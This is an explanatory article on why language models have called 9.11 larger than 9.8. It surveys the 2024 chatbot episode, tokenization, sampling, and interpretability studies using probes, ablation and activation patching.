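# Internal contradictions in language model reasoning and the 9.11 versus 9.8 error

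## What happened when chatbots were asked whether 9.11 or 9.8 is larger?

The 9.11 versus 9.8 error occurs when a language model, the kind of AI system that writes the replies in chatbots such as ChatGPT, gives 9.11 as the larger number. The larger number is 9.8, which equals 9.80 and exceeds 9.11 by 0.69. The error became widely known in July 2024, when several leading chatbots made it in public. Some of the wrong replies also contained working that indicated 9.8 was larger.

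Most of the early tests compared 9.11 with 9.9 instead of 9.8. Other variants of the test compared 13.11 with 13.8 and 8.11 with 8.9. In each pair, the whole-number parts match and the smaller number has more digits after the decimal point, so reading those digits as a whole number, such as 11 against 8 or 9, gives the wrong answer. The variants are not equally hard for every model. Sandoval (2025), in *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors*, studied a small model from Meta that failed on 9.8 against 9.11 but passed on 8.7 against 8.12 in the same format.

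### The July 2024 episode

The question began with a televised vote on *Singer 2024*, a singing competition from Hunan Television in China. The Chinese singer Sun Nan took 13.8% of the vote and finished one place ahead of the American Chanté Moore, who took 13.11%. Sixth Tone's *Chinese Talent Show Exposes Stupidity of AI — and Some Humans* dates the broadcast to 13 July. Some viewers complained that the two singers were ranked in the wrong order, and hashtags about the dispute drew hundreds of millions of views on the social network Weibo. In a poll of 5,191 people, 92% chose 13.8 as the larger number and 8% chose 13.11. Other people asked a chatbot, but that did little to settle the dispute.

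Posts on X by Bill Yuchen Lin, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, and Riley Goodside, who wrote and tested prompts for language models at Scale AI, spread the question beyond China. According to The Star's *Maths test stumps AI models* (2024), a reprint of a South China Morning Post report, OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a model from Mistral AI all answered 9.11 when asked whether 9.9 or 9.11 was larger. Goodside wrote that he did not mean to criticize the models. He argued that developers had already fixed most of the well-known failures, so the remaining ones came as a shock: "any reduction in frequency is also a delayed increase in severity".

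The Chinese news outlet Yicai then asked 12 models whether 9.9 or 9.11 is larger, and eight chose 9.11. Zhang (2024) gave the same count in the China Daily article *Large language models, not good mathematicians at least present* and named GPT-4o among the eight. Sixth Tone listed the four that answered correctly as the chatbots of Alibaba, Baidu, MiniMax and Tencent. TechNode, a technology news site, reported that Baidu's chatbot checked that the whole-number parts matched and then compared the fractional parts, while Tencent's subtracted 9.9 from 9.11 and got a negative number.

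Eight out of twelve is a poor guide to how often any one model failed, because none of these reports mentions repeated tries and the results for single products do not agree. ByteDance's chatbot Doubao is on Sixth Tone's list of failures, but in The Star's report it answered correctly and added the example that US$9.90 is more money than US$9.11. ChatGPT users also got varying results. In *Why 9.11 is larger than 9.9......incredible*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, one person reported on 20 August that GPT-4o now got the question right, but the next person to try it got the wrong answer.

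GPT-4o made other numerical errors at the time. *Number Cookbook*, by Yang, Hu and colleagues, lists its "9.11 > 9.9" alongside a wrong sum of fractions (58/21 for 11/7 + 5/3, which is 68/21) and a product that was off by 300. But the decimal comparison was the example people remembered, probably because a child can check it. On 25 July 2024 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy used 9.11 and 9.9 to illustrate "jagged intelligence", a term he coined for systems that solve complex mathematical problems but fail at very easy ones. O'Toole (2026) reproduces the post in *Phrase*, a note to the American Dialect Society's mailing list.

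The models in these tests are now more than two years old, so finding out how often current models make the mistake requires new tests.

### When 9.11 does come after 9.8

In several everyday systems, 9.11 comes after 9.8 because the point separates two whole numbers. Version 9.11 of a program comes after version 9.8, as does section 9.11 of a book after section 9.8, and verse 9:11 of the Gospel of Matthew after verse 9:8. Where people write dates with the month first, 9.11 is 11 September, three days after 9.8. Liang (2025), in *9.9 vs 9.11*, argues from such cases that the question is ambiguous without context, so a chatbot has to guess the setting and may give a user who meant arithmetic the correct answer for software versions.

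TechNode reported that ChatGPT and Moonshot AI's Kimi first answered wrongly but gave the right answer once users added "in terms of numerical value". That fits Liang's argument but supports it only weakly, because users added the words in a second message, which is itself a hint that something was wrong with the first answer. Yicai's reporters got most of the failing models to change their answers just by challenging them.

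The wording of the wrong replies counts against the excuse that the chatbots were comparing software versions, because many of the replies explicitly discuss decimals. ChatGPT told Sixth Tone's reporters that 13.11 was larger than 13.8 because of its value "when comparing the digits after the decimal point". *Large Language Models Fail Basic Math*, Volkov's secondhand account of the episode, reports that Goodside still got the wrong answer when he restricted the question to real numbers. Version numbers and dates in the training text may well have helped to produce the error, even though these replies were not about software versions, and experimenters have since tested that idea.

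By July 2025, models had shifted toward reading the numbers as decimals. All the models Liang tried treated the bare question as arithmetic and answered 9.9. When he asked which *version* was bigger, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro still answered 9.9, which was now wrong, and Claude Sonnet 4 answered 9.11 but treated the version numbers as decimals in its explanation. Google's later Gemini 3.1 Pro handled the ambiguity better. In Opper's *「9.8は9.11より小さい」は正しいですか?* ("Is it correct that 9.8 is smaller than 9.11?"), it answered no and added that 9.11 may be the later of the two if the numbers are software versions.

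### The wrong comparison and the self-contradiction

Here is a constructed example, made up for illustration and not taken from any model. The question is which number is larger, 9.11 or 9.8, and the reply runs:

> 9.11 is larger than 9.8. To check this, write both numbers with two decimal places. 9.8 becomes 9.80, and 9.80 > 9.11. So the larger number is 9.11.

The reply's first sentence and its final answer both state that 9.11 is larger than 9.8, which is false. Finding this error takes some knowledge of decimals. The reply also contradicts itself, because it states that 9.80 is larger than 9.11. A reader who had never seen a decimal could find the contradiction, as long as they accepted that 9.8 and 9.80 are the same number.

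Either fault can occur alone. *Tool-Augmented Policy Optimization* (2025) prints a reply to this question from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small Alibaba model. The model noted that the whole-number parts were equal, then wrote, "Since 11 is greater than 8, .11 is greater than .8." It concluded that 9.11 was larger. The reply is internally consistent but wrong about how decimals work. Conversely, if the last sentence of the constructed reply were changed to "So the larger number is 9.8", the final answer would be right, but the reply would still open with a statement that its own working refutes.

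Some chatbot replies both contradicted themselves and reached the wrong answer. Opper's *Which number is larger?*, an undated poll by an AI vendor, tested a mixture of new, old and very small models on 9.11 versus 9.9. Mistral Small first wrote that 9.9 was larger because its first decimal digit was 9 and not 1. It then wrote that 9.11 was larger "when considering the whole number part", which is 9 in both numbers, went back to 9.9 for the decimal part, and gave 9.11 as its final answer. The contradiction in GLM 4.7 Flash's reply is easier to miss. The model correctly rewrote the numbers as 9.110 and 9.900, then stated that both had a 1 in the tenths place, although 9.900 has a 9 there. The rest of its reasoning was orderly and led to 9.11.

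Llama 4 Scout, also in Opper's poll, gave a consistent reply, though it initially looks contradictory. The reply mentioned that 9.11 seems larger at first glance because 11 is greater than 9, but then rejected that answer by rewriting 9.9 as 9.90 and settled on 9.9.

ChatGPT told Sixth Tone in one reply that 13.80 is greater than 13.11, and in a reply to a different prompt that 13.11 is larger than 13.8. These answers are inconsistent with each other, but neither reply necessarily contradicts itself.

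### How a model produces a reply

A language model reads and writes text in chunks called tokens. A program called a tokenizer splits the text into these chunks before the model reads it. According to *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of how models handle numbers, tokenizers usually split 9.11 into "9", "." and "11", and 9.9 into "9", "." and "9". Each token has an identification number, which is only a label. In the OpenAI tokenizer that Volkov describes, "9" has the label 24 and "11" has the label 994. Tokenizers differ in where they split text. Llama 3 8B, a small Meta model, has a single token for every whole number from 0 to 999, according to *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* (2024). The "11" in 9.11 can therefore reach a model as a single token that doesn't show that its digits stand for one tenth and one hundredth.

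Zhang reported in July 2024 that the models probably found the two 9s equal and then compared 11 with 9, and the 2026 survey still explains the error this way. The split into tokens makes this explanation plausible but doesn't prove it, because a model that answers correctly has usually received the same tokens.

A language model writes a reply one token at a time. It computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and software turns the scores into probabilities, picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. If a reply opens with the answer, its first two tokens are "9" and "." for either number. The third token, "11" or "8", determines which number the model names, before it has written any explanation.

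The software usually picks a token by sampling, which means drawing one at random according to the tokens' probabilities. The same question can therefore get different answers on different tries, so a single screenshot is weak evidence of whether a model gets the question right. A setting called temperature controls how much chance is involved. A token's probability is proportional to e^(z/T), where z is its score and T is the temperature. If "11" scores one point higher than "8", the odds in its favour are about 2.7 to 1 at temperature 1 and about 7.4 to 1 at temperature 0.5. At temperature 0, the software always picks the top-scoring token. Repeating a question should then give the same reply, so an experimenter learns little more from a thousand repetitions than from one.

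A chatbot also receives more text than the user types. The chat template adds fixed markers that show the model where the user's message begins and ends and where its own reply should start. This added text can strongly affect the answer. Sandoval gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct the question "Which is bigger: 9.8 or 9.11?" at temperature 0 in three layouts. The model was always right in a plain layout that ended with "Answer:" and always wrong when the question was formatted with "Q:" and "A:". With the official chat template, the paper reports an error rate of 100% in one passage and 95% in another. The two numbers were the same in all three layouts, so how they split into tokens cannot by itself explain the difference.

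A chain of thought is the series of reasoning steps a model writes before, or along with, its answer. In 2024 users often had to ask for one. Kimi and Baichuan's chatbot Baixiaoying both apologized and corrected their answers after a user led them through the problem step by step. Developers have since trained reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before answering without being asked. *Concise Reasoning in the Lens of Lagrangian Optimization* (2025) gives an example in which DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a very small reasoning model, compares 8.11 with 8.9. The model noted that the whole-number parts matched, rewrote 0.9 as 0.90, compared that with 0.11 and chose 8.9. It then repeated the whole comparison as a numbered solution. A model generates its chain of thought one token at a time, like the rest of its reply, and any step can contain an error.

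The remaining terms describe the model's computation between reading the text and scoring the next token. This computation runs through a stack of layers (32 in Llama-3.1-8B). At each layer, the model holds a hidden state for every token, which is a list of numbers (a few thousand in a model of this size) that represents the text at that point. Each layer updates the hidden states it receives from the layer below, using attention heads and neurons. An attention head moves information between positions. For example, it can carry information about the "8" and the "11" in the question to the position where the model is about to name the larger number. Each layer of Llama-3.1-8B has 32 attention heads. A neuron works at only one position, where it produces a single number based on how strongly it responds to a particular pattern in the hidden state. That number then feeds into the update. The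 top layer's hidden state at the last token determines the scores for the next token, so the information that decides between "11" and "8" has to reach that hidden state before the model answers.

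## How does a language model represent a number such as 9.11?

To compare 9.11 with 9.8, a model needs hidden states that carry usable information about both numbers. The comparison can go wrong in the tokens that enter the model, or later, in what the layers compute from them and use to produce the answer. Most popular explanations of the error consider only the tokens.

### How tokenizers split 9.11 and 9.8

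Tokenizers usually split 9.11 into "9", "." and "11", and 9.8 into "9", "." and "8". The common explanation of the error is that the model compares the last tokens, 11 and 8, as whole numbers.

That comparison fails because the value of a token after a decimal point depends on its length. A k-digit token showing the number t is worth t/10^k straight after a decimal point, so "8" is worth 8/10 and "11" is worth 11/100. As a whole number, the same token is worth t. The model has to learn both rules from text, because the token contains neither. The token's identification number only selects an embedding, the list of numbers that the first layer receives.

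Not all tokenizers produce an "11" token. *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026) lists how five families of models split numbers such as 9, 10, 99 and 100. Llama 3 keeps each number as a single token, while Gemma, Qwen, Mistral and Phi models split them into digits. These four families should therefore receive 9.11 as "9", ".", "1" and "1". If the "11" token caused the error, they should not make it. But a Qwen model combined the two separate digits into eleven, writing that .11 is greater than .8 because 11 is greater than 8.

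More direct evidence that tokenization cannot be the whole cause comes from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, whose answer changed with the layout of the prompt although the number tokens did not. Sandoval attributes the failure to the layout with "Q:" and "A:" in the main text, but lists that layout in an appendix as the one that works. The conclusion about tokenization holds whichever layout causes the failure.

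The model's results on other numbers also suggest that it doesn't simply compare the last tokens. In the "Q:" and "A:" layout, Sandoval reports correct answers for 8.7 against 8.12, 7.85 against 7.9, and 3.4 against 3.25, and wrong answers for 9.8 against 9.11 and 10.9 against 10.11. A model that compared the last tokens as whole numbers would get all five pairs wrong. Both failures involve a number ending in .11, but five pairs are too few to show what distinguishes them from the correct answers.

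Sandoval also tested two versions of Google's small Gemma-2B. The error rate was 80% for the base version and 5% after instruction tuning, which is extra training in following requests and does not change how the model splits digits. These percentages may be unreliable, because the paper describes ten runs per model, which cannot produce a rate of 5%.

Tokenization does affect arithmetic, though. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 have a token for every number of one, two or three digits, and their tokenizer groups digits from the left, so 11831536 becomes 118, 315 and 36. Singh and Strouse (2024), in *Tokenization counts*, added commas to force the split 11, 831 and 536, which lines up with thousands and millions. Both models then did much better at arithmetic. *AI-rithmetic* (2026) reports that GPT-5 was still significantly more accurate on numbers whose length is a multiple of three, where every token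 holds three digits. Errors in lining up digits followed the same three-digit pattern in GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.1.

In each of these cases the model has to line up digits from tokens of unequal length, and "11" and "8" pose the same difficulty on a small scale. Uneven tokens may well make the wrong answer more likely without guaranteeing it. The survey *Numeracy in Large Language Models* attributes differences between current models to their tokenizers. In its tests, Claude Opus 4.6 could compare much longer decimals than GPT-5.4 or Gemini 3 before its accuracy fell below 90%. But those models also differ in size, training text and training method, so the comparison cannot isolate the tokenizer's effect.

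### The same mistake in schoolchildren

Children make the same mistake, though they see every digit and have no tokenizer. *Inhibitory control and decimal number comparison in school-aged children* describes experiments in which children picked the larger of two decimals. They did worse when the smaller number had more digits, as with 1.5 and 1.45, than on pairs such as 1.5 and 1.4. The researchers attribute this to a misconception that a number with more digits is larger, which is true of whole numbers, and children learn those first.

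Another result from the same study suggests that the children had to suppress the rule. The rule gives the right answer for a pair such as 1.545 and 1.4, but children did worse on such pairs just after a pair like 1.5 and 1.45, where the rule gives the wrong answer, than just after a neutral pair. The researchers note that one of their experiments had few participants. The habit seems to persist into adulthood. *Evidence for a visuospatial bias in decimal number comparison* found that adolescents and adults also took longer when the smaller decimal had more digits, as in 0.6 against 0.131.

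The rules "more digits means larger" and "read the digits after the point as a whole number" both make 9.11 larger than 9.8. They give different answers for 9.4 and 9.03, because 9.03 has more digits but a smaller ending (3 against 4). A test of children or models needs pairs like this to distinguish the two rules.

The parallel with children shows that a reader can see every digit and still make the mistake, by applying a rule that works for whole numbers. Language models may make it for a different reason, and finding out requires looking at what happens inside them.

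### How a probe works

The main tool for this is a probe, a simple classifier or regression that researchers train to read one piece of information from a model's hidden states. Suppose they want to know whether the hidden state at the end of a question reveals which of two numbers is larger. They run thousands of such questions through the model and save the hidden state each time, along with the correct answer. A linear probe then computes a score

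w · h + b

where h is the hidden state, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a constant. Training adjusts only w and b, so that the score is positive when the first number is larger and negative when the second is. The language model stays as it was. Finally, the researchers test the probe on questions that it did not see in training.

If the probe does well on the new questions, the hidden states contain the information in a form that one weighted sum can extract, but the model may not use that information when it answers. If the probe does badly, the information may be missing or in a form too complicated for the probe to extract.

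### Evidence for separate digits

*Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, by Levy and Geva, starts from the mistakes that models make in arithmetic. Llama 3 8B was given 5,000 sums of seven numbers, with totals below 1,000. Most of its wrong totals were off by an exact multiple of 10 or 100. When the right total is 833, for instance, the model is more likely to write 633 or 823 than 831 or 834. If it held each number as a single quantity with some noise, its wrong totals should cluster just above and below the right one. In sums of four to eight numbers, about 80% of the errors involved a single wrong digit, which was often not the last one. GPT-4o made the same kind of error on longer sums.

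They then had Llama 3 8B compare whole numbers from 0 to 999 that differ in one digit, with prompts such as "between 121 or 171, the larger number is:". The model was right on 94% of pairs that differ in the units digit, 97% of those that differ in the tens and 92% of those that differ in the hundreds. Accuracy was lowest for the hundreds, where the numbers are furthest apart. If the model represented each number as a single noisy quantity, it would find 501 and 502 far harder to compare than 121 and 821.

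To look for the digits in the hidden states, Levy and Geva used circular probes. Such a probe reads two values from the hidden state and treats them as a point on a circle, on which the ten digits sit 36 degrees apart. A digit t belongs at the point

(cos(2πt/10), sin(2πt/10))

so 0 is at 0 degrees, 5 is directly opposite at 180, and 8 is at 288. Each decimal place has its own probe. The researchers trained the probes on 1,800 of the numbers up to 2,000 and tested them on the other 200. Averaged over all but the earliest layers, the probes recovered every digit of a number 91% of the time in Llama 3 8B and 92% in Mistral 7B. They did much worse when the researchers wrote the numbers in other bases, usually below 20%, although base 5 did better than most. A single probe for the whole value, with 2,000 points on one circle, found the exact number less than 1% of the time.

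The result is informative because the two models have different tokenizers. Mistral 7B receives each digit separately, but Llama 3 8B receives a number like 375 as a single token. Its hidden states still contain the digits, so it must have learned in training which digits each token stands for. It can therefore soon recover the two 1s from the "11" token in 9.11.

Levy and Geva also tested whether Llama 3 8B uses the digits. They gave it prompts such as "375 + 0 =", which it normally completes with 375, and changed the hidden state of the number partway through. Reversing the signs of the two values that a probe reads moves the point to the opposite side of the circle, which adds 5 to the digit and drops any carry. Doing this to the tens digit of 375 should make the model write 325. The model wrote exactly the intended number in 10% to 15% of cases, depending on the digit, and came close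 in about half. These rates are low, given that the researchers also multiplied the reversed values by 19 to strengthen the effect, but a similar change to a linear representation of the whole value achieved less than 1%. The digits therefore have some influence on the output, but they may share it with other representations.

Sandoval attributes errors such as ranking 9.11 above 9.8 to this digit-by-digit representation. The representation alone does not explain the error, because comparing the digits with the decimal points lined up gives the right answer. The whole parts are equal, and 8 tenths is more than 1 tenth. The comparison goes wrong only if the model assigns digits to the wrong places, for example by treating "11" as one ten and one unit and "8" as eight units. Levy and Geva studied only whole numbers and left fractions to later research, so their probes do not show which places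 a model assigns to digits after a decimal point.

### Evidence for magnitude

In *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026) studied how models represent a number's size rather than its digits. They asked models questions like "Which is larger, 5.7 × 10^2 or 580?" The answer is 580, since 5.7 × 10^2 is 570, but mixing scientific and ordinary notation makes this hard to tell from how the digits look. They generated 11,200 questions, with numbers of two to nine digits, and kept 1,600 of them for the final test.

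The researchers tested seven open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, the values adjusted during training. One probe read the hidden state at the last token of each number and predicted the number's base-2 logarithm. In Mistral-7B, this recovered the numbers with a median error of about 2.3%, but the error rose to 19.06% on numbers in real scientific papers. The lower error is partly due to the uniform test sentences, as the researchers acknowledge. It also depends on training the probe on both ordinary decimals and scientific notation. A probe trained only on decimals explained just 56% of the variation in size when tested on scientific notation, and one trained only on scientific notation explained 34% when tested on decimals. The model seems to encode size somewhat differently in the two notations.

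An error of 2.3% is small, but many comparisons need more precision. When Yuchi and colleagues compared the two predicted sizes to decide which number was larger, accuracy fell once the numbers were within a factor of two of each other. It reached chance level when the base-2 logarithm of their ratio was below 0.2, which means a difference of less than about 15%. 9.8 is only about 7.6% larger than 9.11 (a logarithm of about 0.105). If decimals behave like the numbers in this experiment, a model cannot rely on such a rough estimate of size to tell these two apart.

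The researchers therefore trained another probe, a classifier that reads the hidden state at the end of the question and directly predicts which number is larger. It did better than comparing the predicted sizes, and in four of the seven models it was much more reliable on close pairs. They take this as a sign that those four models compare the numbers internally when prompted to. Across the seven models, the classifier was right 93.5% to 98.9% of the time. The models' written answers were right only 50% to 70% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

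| Model | Written answer | Probe | Written answer after ordinary fine-tuning | Written answer after fine-tuning with probe loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 57.81% | 95.62% | 86.69% | 89.69% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 64.19% | 97.38% | 84.06% | 95.19% |
| Llama-2-7B | 50.81% | 98.44% | 94.44% | 94.56% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 55.06% | 94.81% | 96.44% | 95.81% |
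| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | 50.00% | 96.44% | 95.69% | 99.31% |
| OLMo-2-1124-7B | 53.44% | 93.50% | 87.75% | 90.25% |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.00% | 98.88% | 96.19% | 99.00% |
| Average | 57.33% | 96.44% | 91.61% | 94.83% |

OpenAI's GPT-4.1 answered 94.19% of the questions correctly, and the smaller GPT-4.1-mini answered 92.12% correctly. Outsiders cannot see these models' hidden states, so neither figure can be compared with a probe result.

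Part of the large gap between probe and written answer comes from how the researchers measured the two. Before each question, they showed the models one solved example. Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B largely ignored the numbers and nearly always named the second one. When the researchers swapped the two numbers in the example, Llama-2-7B switched too, always choosing the position of the example's correct answer. Its score of 50.81% is a poor measure of how well it handles numbers, because it was copying the example's pattern. With up to five examples, every model improved, though the small ones stayed near chance when the numbers were within about 7% of each other. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini got 75% to 85% of those close pairs right.

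The probe was also trained on 8,000 labelled questions, while the model saw only one example before answering. Yuchi and colleagues later made the comparison fairer by fine-tuning the models on the same 8,000 questions, which means they continued training them on this one task. The average accuracy of the written answers rose from 57.33% to 91.61%, not far below the probes' 96.44%. Much of the information in the hidden states can therefore reach the answer after a modest amount of training.

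They then repeated the fine-tuning with an extra goal. Training works by reducing a loss, a number that measures how wrong the output is. The new loss was

L_total = L_LM + 0.02 × L_cls

where L_LM measures errors in the written answer and L_cls measures errors of a probe attached to a layer about 90% of the way up. Reducing the total pushes the model toward hidden states from which the probe can read the comparison more easily. Average accuracy rose again, to 94.83%.

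Yuchi and colleagues conclude that better internal representations cause better answers, but the evidence is weaker than the averages suggest. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B gained 11 points from the probe loss and accounts for about half of the total improvement, whereas Llama-2-7B hardly changed and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct lost 0.6 points. Because the probe loss contains the correct answer to each question, it also trains the model further on the same task. This extra training could explain some of the gain, even if the model never extracts the comparison from its representations the way the probe does.

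The researchers acknowledge the study's main limitation, that a probe shows what information a model represents but not whether the model uses it. They did not alter the hidden states while a model was answering to see whether the answer changed. Models whose first three layers gave better probe results also tended to write more correct answers, and the clearest information appeared only in higher layers. The researchers speculate that the information may get lost because it arrives too late for the remaining layers to use, but this remains a guess because they studied only seven models.

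### Can both kinds of representation coexist?

Levy and Geva could almost never read a number's whole value from the hidden states, while Yuchi and colleagues read it to within a few percent. These results are compatible because the two tests require very different precision. In Levy and Geva's test, neighbouring numbers on a circle with 2,000 points are only 0.18 degrees apart, so a slight error gives the wrong number. A probe that is typically off by 2.3% would fail that test almost every time, yet it can easily distinguish 570 from 5,700. A model could hold both a rough size and a set of digits in the same hidden state, and Levy and Geva explicitly allow for this possibility.

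Other experiments have found information about both a number's digits and its size. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) tested eight models, from 124 million to 671 billion parameters, and recovered the last digit of a number almost perfectly from all of them. This also worked for numbers up to 999,999, which take two or three tokens each. *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (Cacioli, 2026) measured the distances between the hidden states for 26 whole numbers between 1 and 1,000. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct, these distances matched the differences between the numbers' logarithms much more closely than the differences between the numbers themselves. On a logarithmic scale, 10 and 20 are as far apart as 100 and 200.

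Cacioli estimates that size on the logarithmic scale accounts for 55% to 63% of the variation in these distances, and digit structure for only 8% to 15%. But Cacioli's measure of digit structure is the number of digits, so it treats 120 and 985 as alike, whereas Levy and Geva's probes read which digits a number has. The percentages therefore cannot show that size matters more than digits in a model's representation of a number.

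A model's judgments of how similar two numbers are also reflect both their values and their digits as text. Marjieh, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025), in *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?*, asked six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to rate the similarity of all pairs of numbers from 0 to 999. They compared the ratings with numerical distance, measured on a logarithmic scale, and with edit distance, the smallest number of character changes that turns one string into the other. The edit distance between 100 and 200, for example, is 1. On average, numerical distance alone explained about 61% of the variation in the ratings, edit distance alone 21%, and the two together 73%.

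The share that edit distance explained rose to 31% when the prompt marked the numbers as text strings. It fell only to 16% when the prompt marked them as integers, even though integers have only one sensible reading. Marjieh and colleagues also built a more practical test, in which a model had to choose the test tube whose concentration was closest to a target. For a target of 331, the options might be 231, which differs by one character, and 357, which is much closer in value. String similarity led to some wrong choices. A number such as 9.11 can also be read as a version or a date, and a model that never fully settles on one reading could be influenced by several when it compares numbers.

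None of this shows which representation a model uses when it answers. Cacioli tested this by shifting the hidden states of Llama-3-8B-Instruct along the direction that encodes size while the model compared quantities such as "three dozen" and "twenty-eight". At layer 5, this changed the probability of its answers by 2.8 percentage points, about four times as much as a shift in a random direction. At layer 23, where the hidden states were ordered most neatly by size, the shift had barely more effect than a random one. Cacioli warns that 26 numbers are too few to identify a single direction precisely in hidden states of 4,096 values, and that the upper layers may use size in a way this method misses. Even so, finding numbers neatly ordered by size in the hidden states is not enough to conclude that the model uses that ordering.

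Mistral-7B-Instruct's hidden states were ordered by number size much like Llama's, but when Cacioli asked it which of two numbers, such as 47 and 83, was larger, it scored 50% because it favoured one answer position regardless of the numbers. Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 99.9% on the same task. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization* (2026) reports a similar mismatch for addition. Extra training made the last digit of a sum easy to read from the hidden states, but accuracy still collapsed when the numbers had more digits than those in training.

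A rough sense of size is probably too coarse to determine whether 9.8 or 9.11 is larger, so the answer would have to depend on the digits. Even when the hidden states contain the digits, the model can answer wrongly if it assigns them to the wrong places or if another interpretation of the number has more influence on the answer.

### Why did the models score 100% when both numbers had the same notation?

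A footnote in Yuchi and colleagues' paper states that language models compared numbers in the same notation with 100% accuracy. Yet one of the models in the study, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, failed on 9.8 and 9.11 in Sandoval's experiments and was right only about 55% of the time in a broader test of decimal pairs. Both Sandoval and Yuchi and colleagues used temperature 0, so random token selection does not explain the difference.

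Yuchi and colleagues built each pair from numbers with the same number of digits before the decimal point, and at least two. In the version of their data with decimals, they added zero to four random digits after the point to each number separately. The numbers in a pair can therefore have decimals of different lengths, like 9.8 and 9.11, but their whole-number parts nearly always differ, as in the paper's example of 570.23 and 871.6. If the numbers were drawn evenly, two of them would share a two-digit whole part about once in 90 pairs and a three-digit one about once in 900. In all the other pairs, a model can ignore everything after the decimal point and still be right, so the length of the decimals can mislead it only when the whole parts match.

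The prompts also differed, since Yuchi and colleagues put a solved example before each question and Sandoval asked the question on its own. Results for plain whole numbers show how much such details matter. Llama 3 8B scored 92% to 97% when Levy and Geva gave it a sentence to complete, while Mistral-7B-Instruct scored 50% when Cacioli gave it options labelled A and B. A model that scores 100% with one prompt may therefore score lower with another.

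The footnote doesn't state how many pairs the researchers tried, or whether any had both numbers in scientific notation. This matters because 980 and 911 become 9.8 × 10^2 and 9.11 × 10^2 in that form, so the model again has to compare 9.8 with 9.11. Testing 9.8 against 9.11, and many similar pairs, with the same prompt and its solved example would show whether the numbers or the wording made the difference.

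## What pushes the model towards the wrong number?

Probes don't explain why a model whose hidden states contain the right comparison still writes the wrong number. To find the cause, researchers change something inside the model and see whether the answer changes. Three such experiments deal with decimals such as 9.8 and 9.11. All three used small models that anyone can download, because outsiders cannot alter the inside of a commercial chatbot. The experimenters scored only the model's answer, so their results cover the wrong comparison but not self-contradiction.

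### How ablation and activation patching work

Ablation means switching off chosen parts of a model, such as a few neurons or attention heads, while it processes a prompt. Later layers still take input from the missing part, so the experimenter has to substitute a value for its output. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2026) reviews the common choices, including zero ablation, which replaces the part's normal output with 0, and mean ablation, which replaces it with the part's average output over many prompts. If ablating a part changes the model's answer from wrong to right, that part probably helped cause the error.

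The result of an ablation can depend on the value that replaces a neuron's output. Suppose a neuron outputs about 5 on every prompt, and later layers depend on that constant. Setting it to 0 could change the answer even if the neuron has nothing to do with decimals. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) warns that zero ablation can cause artificial disruptions of this sort. Mean ablation would leave this neuron at about 5.

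Activation patching replaces f(x) with f(x′), the output of the same part when the model reads a different prompt x′. To study 9.8 and 9.11, an experimenter would go through these steps:

1. Run the model on a prompt that it answers correctly and save its internal values.
2. Run it on a prompt that it answers wrongly.
3. Repeat the wrong run, but overwrite one part's output with the saved value and let the later layers compute as usual.
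4. Measure how far the answer has moved toward the correct one.

For the last step, let D be the score of the token "8" minus the score of the token "11" at the point where the model is about to name one of them. The effect of the patch is then

recovery = (D_patched − D_wrong) / (D_correct − D_wrong)

If D is 3 in the correct run, −2 in the wrong run and 2 after the patch, the recovery is 4/5, or 80%. Patching each layer and head in turn shows where a patch has the most effect.

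Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds*, used a similar measure to find how Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct picks the larger of a pair of two-digit whole numbers. One attention head in layer 14 copies information about the first number to the position of the second. Six neurons in that layer and six in the next then compare the two, some of them only within a limited range of values. When the researchers copied values from a run on 60 and 10 into a run on 3 and 10, the model answered 3, so the copied values carried the position of the larger number and not the number itself. The study explains a comparison that works, but its pairs always had different first digits, so it doesn't show what happens when the whole-number parts match.

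Even a successful patch can mislead, because it shows only that a part of the model can change the answer in one particular set-up. *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026) distinguishes this from explaining the model's whole method. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) describes earlier work in which a patch changed the output through a normally dormant pathway.

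A patch can also carry more information than the experimenter intended. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, found a head in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct that seemed to help with adding clock times. Removing a group of heads that included it damaged the answers, and restoring its normal output repaired most of the damage. Quirke then copied the head's output from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt. The log-probability of the addition answer rose by 1.209, which suggested that the head carried the instruction to add. But a control patch from another subtraction prompt raised it by 1.338, so the head had carried general information about the prompt rather than the operation.

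### Neurons tied to Bible verses

In October 2024 the non-profit research lab Transluce released *Monitor*, an interface by Meng, Huang and colleagues that shows which neurons influence a reply from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and lets users turn them up or down. One of its demonstrations was the 9.8 versus 9.11 error. According to Sandoval, the main suspected causes were groups of neurons associated with the September 11 attacks and with Bible verses. Both associations fit the error, because 9.11 comes after 9.8 as a date and as a verse number.

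To test this, Meng and colleagues wrote questions comparing X.Y with X.Z, where X runs from 1 to 20, Y from 6 to 9 and Z from 10 to 13. Two question templates and both orders of the numbers made 20 × 4 × 4 × 2 × 2 = 1,280 questions. Llama answered 55% of them correctly. It scored 100% when Z had only one digit, so it made errors only when one number had more decimal places than the other.

Switching off 500 neurons tied to Bible verses, about 0.1% of the model's total, raised the score from 55% to 76%, cutting errors by nearly half. Switching off random neurons left the score between 54% and 57%. Switching off more than one group together raised it slightly further, to 79% according to the paper's figure or 77% according to its text.

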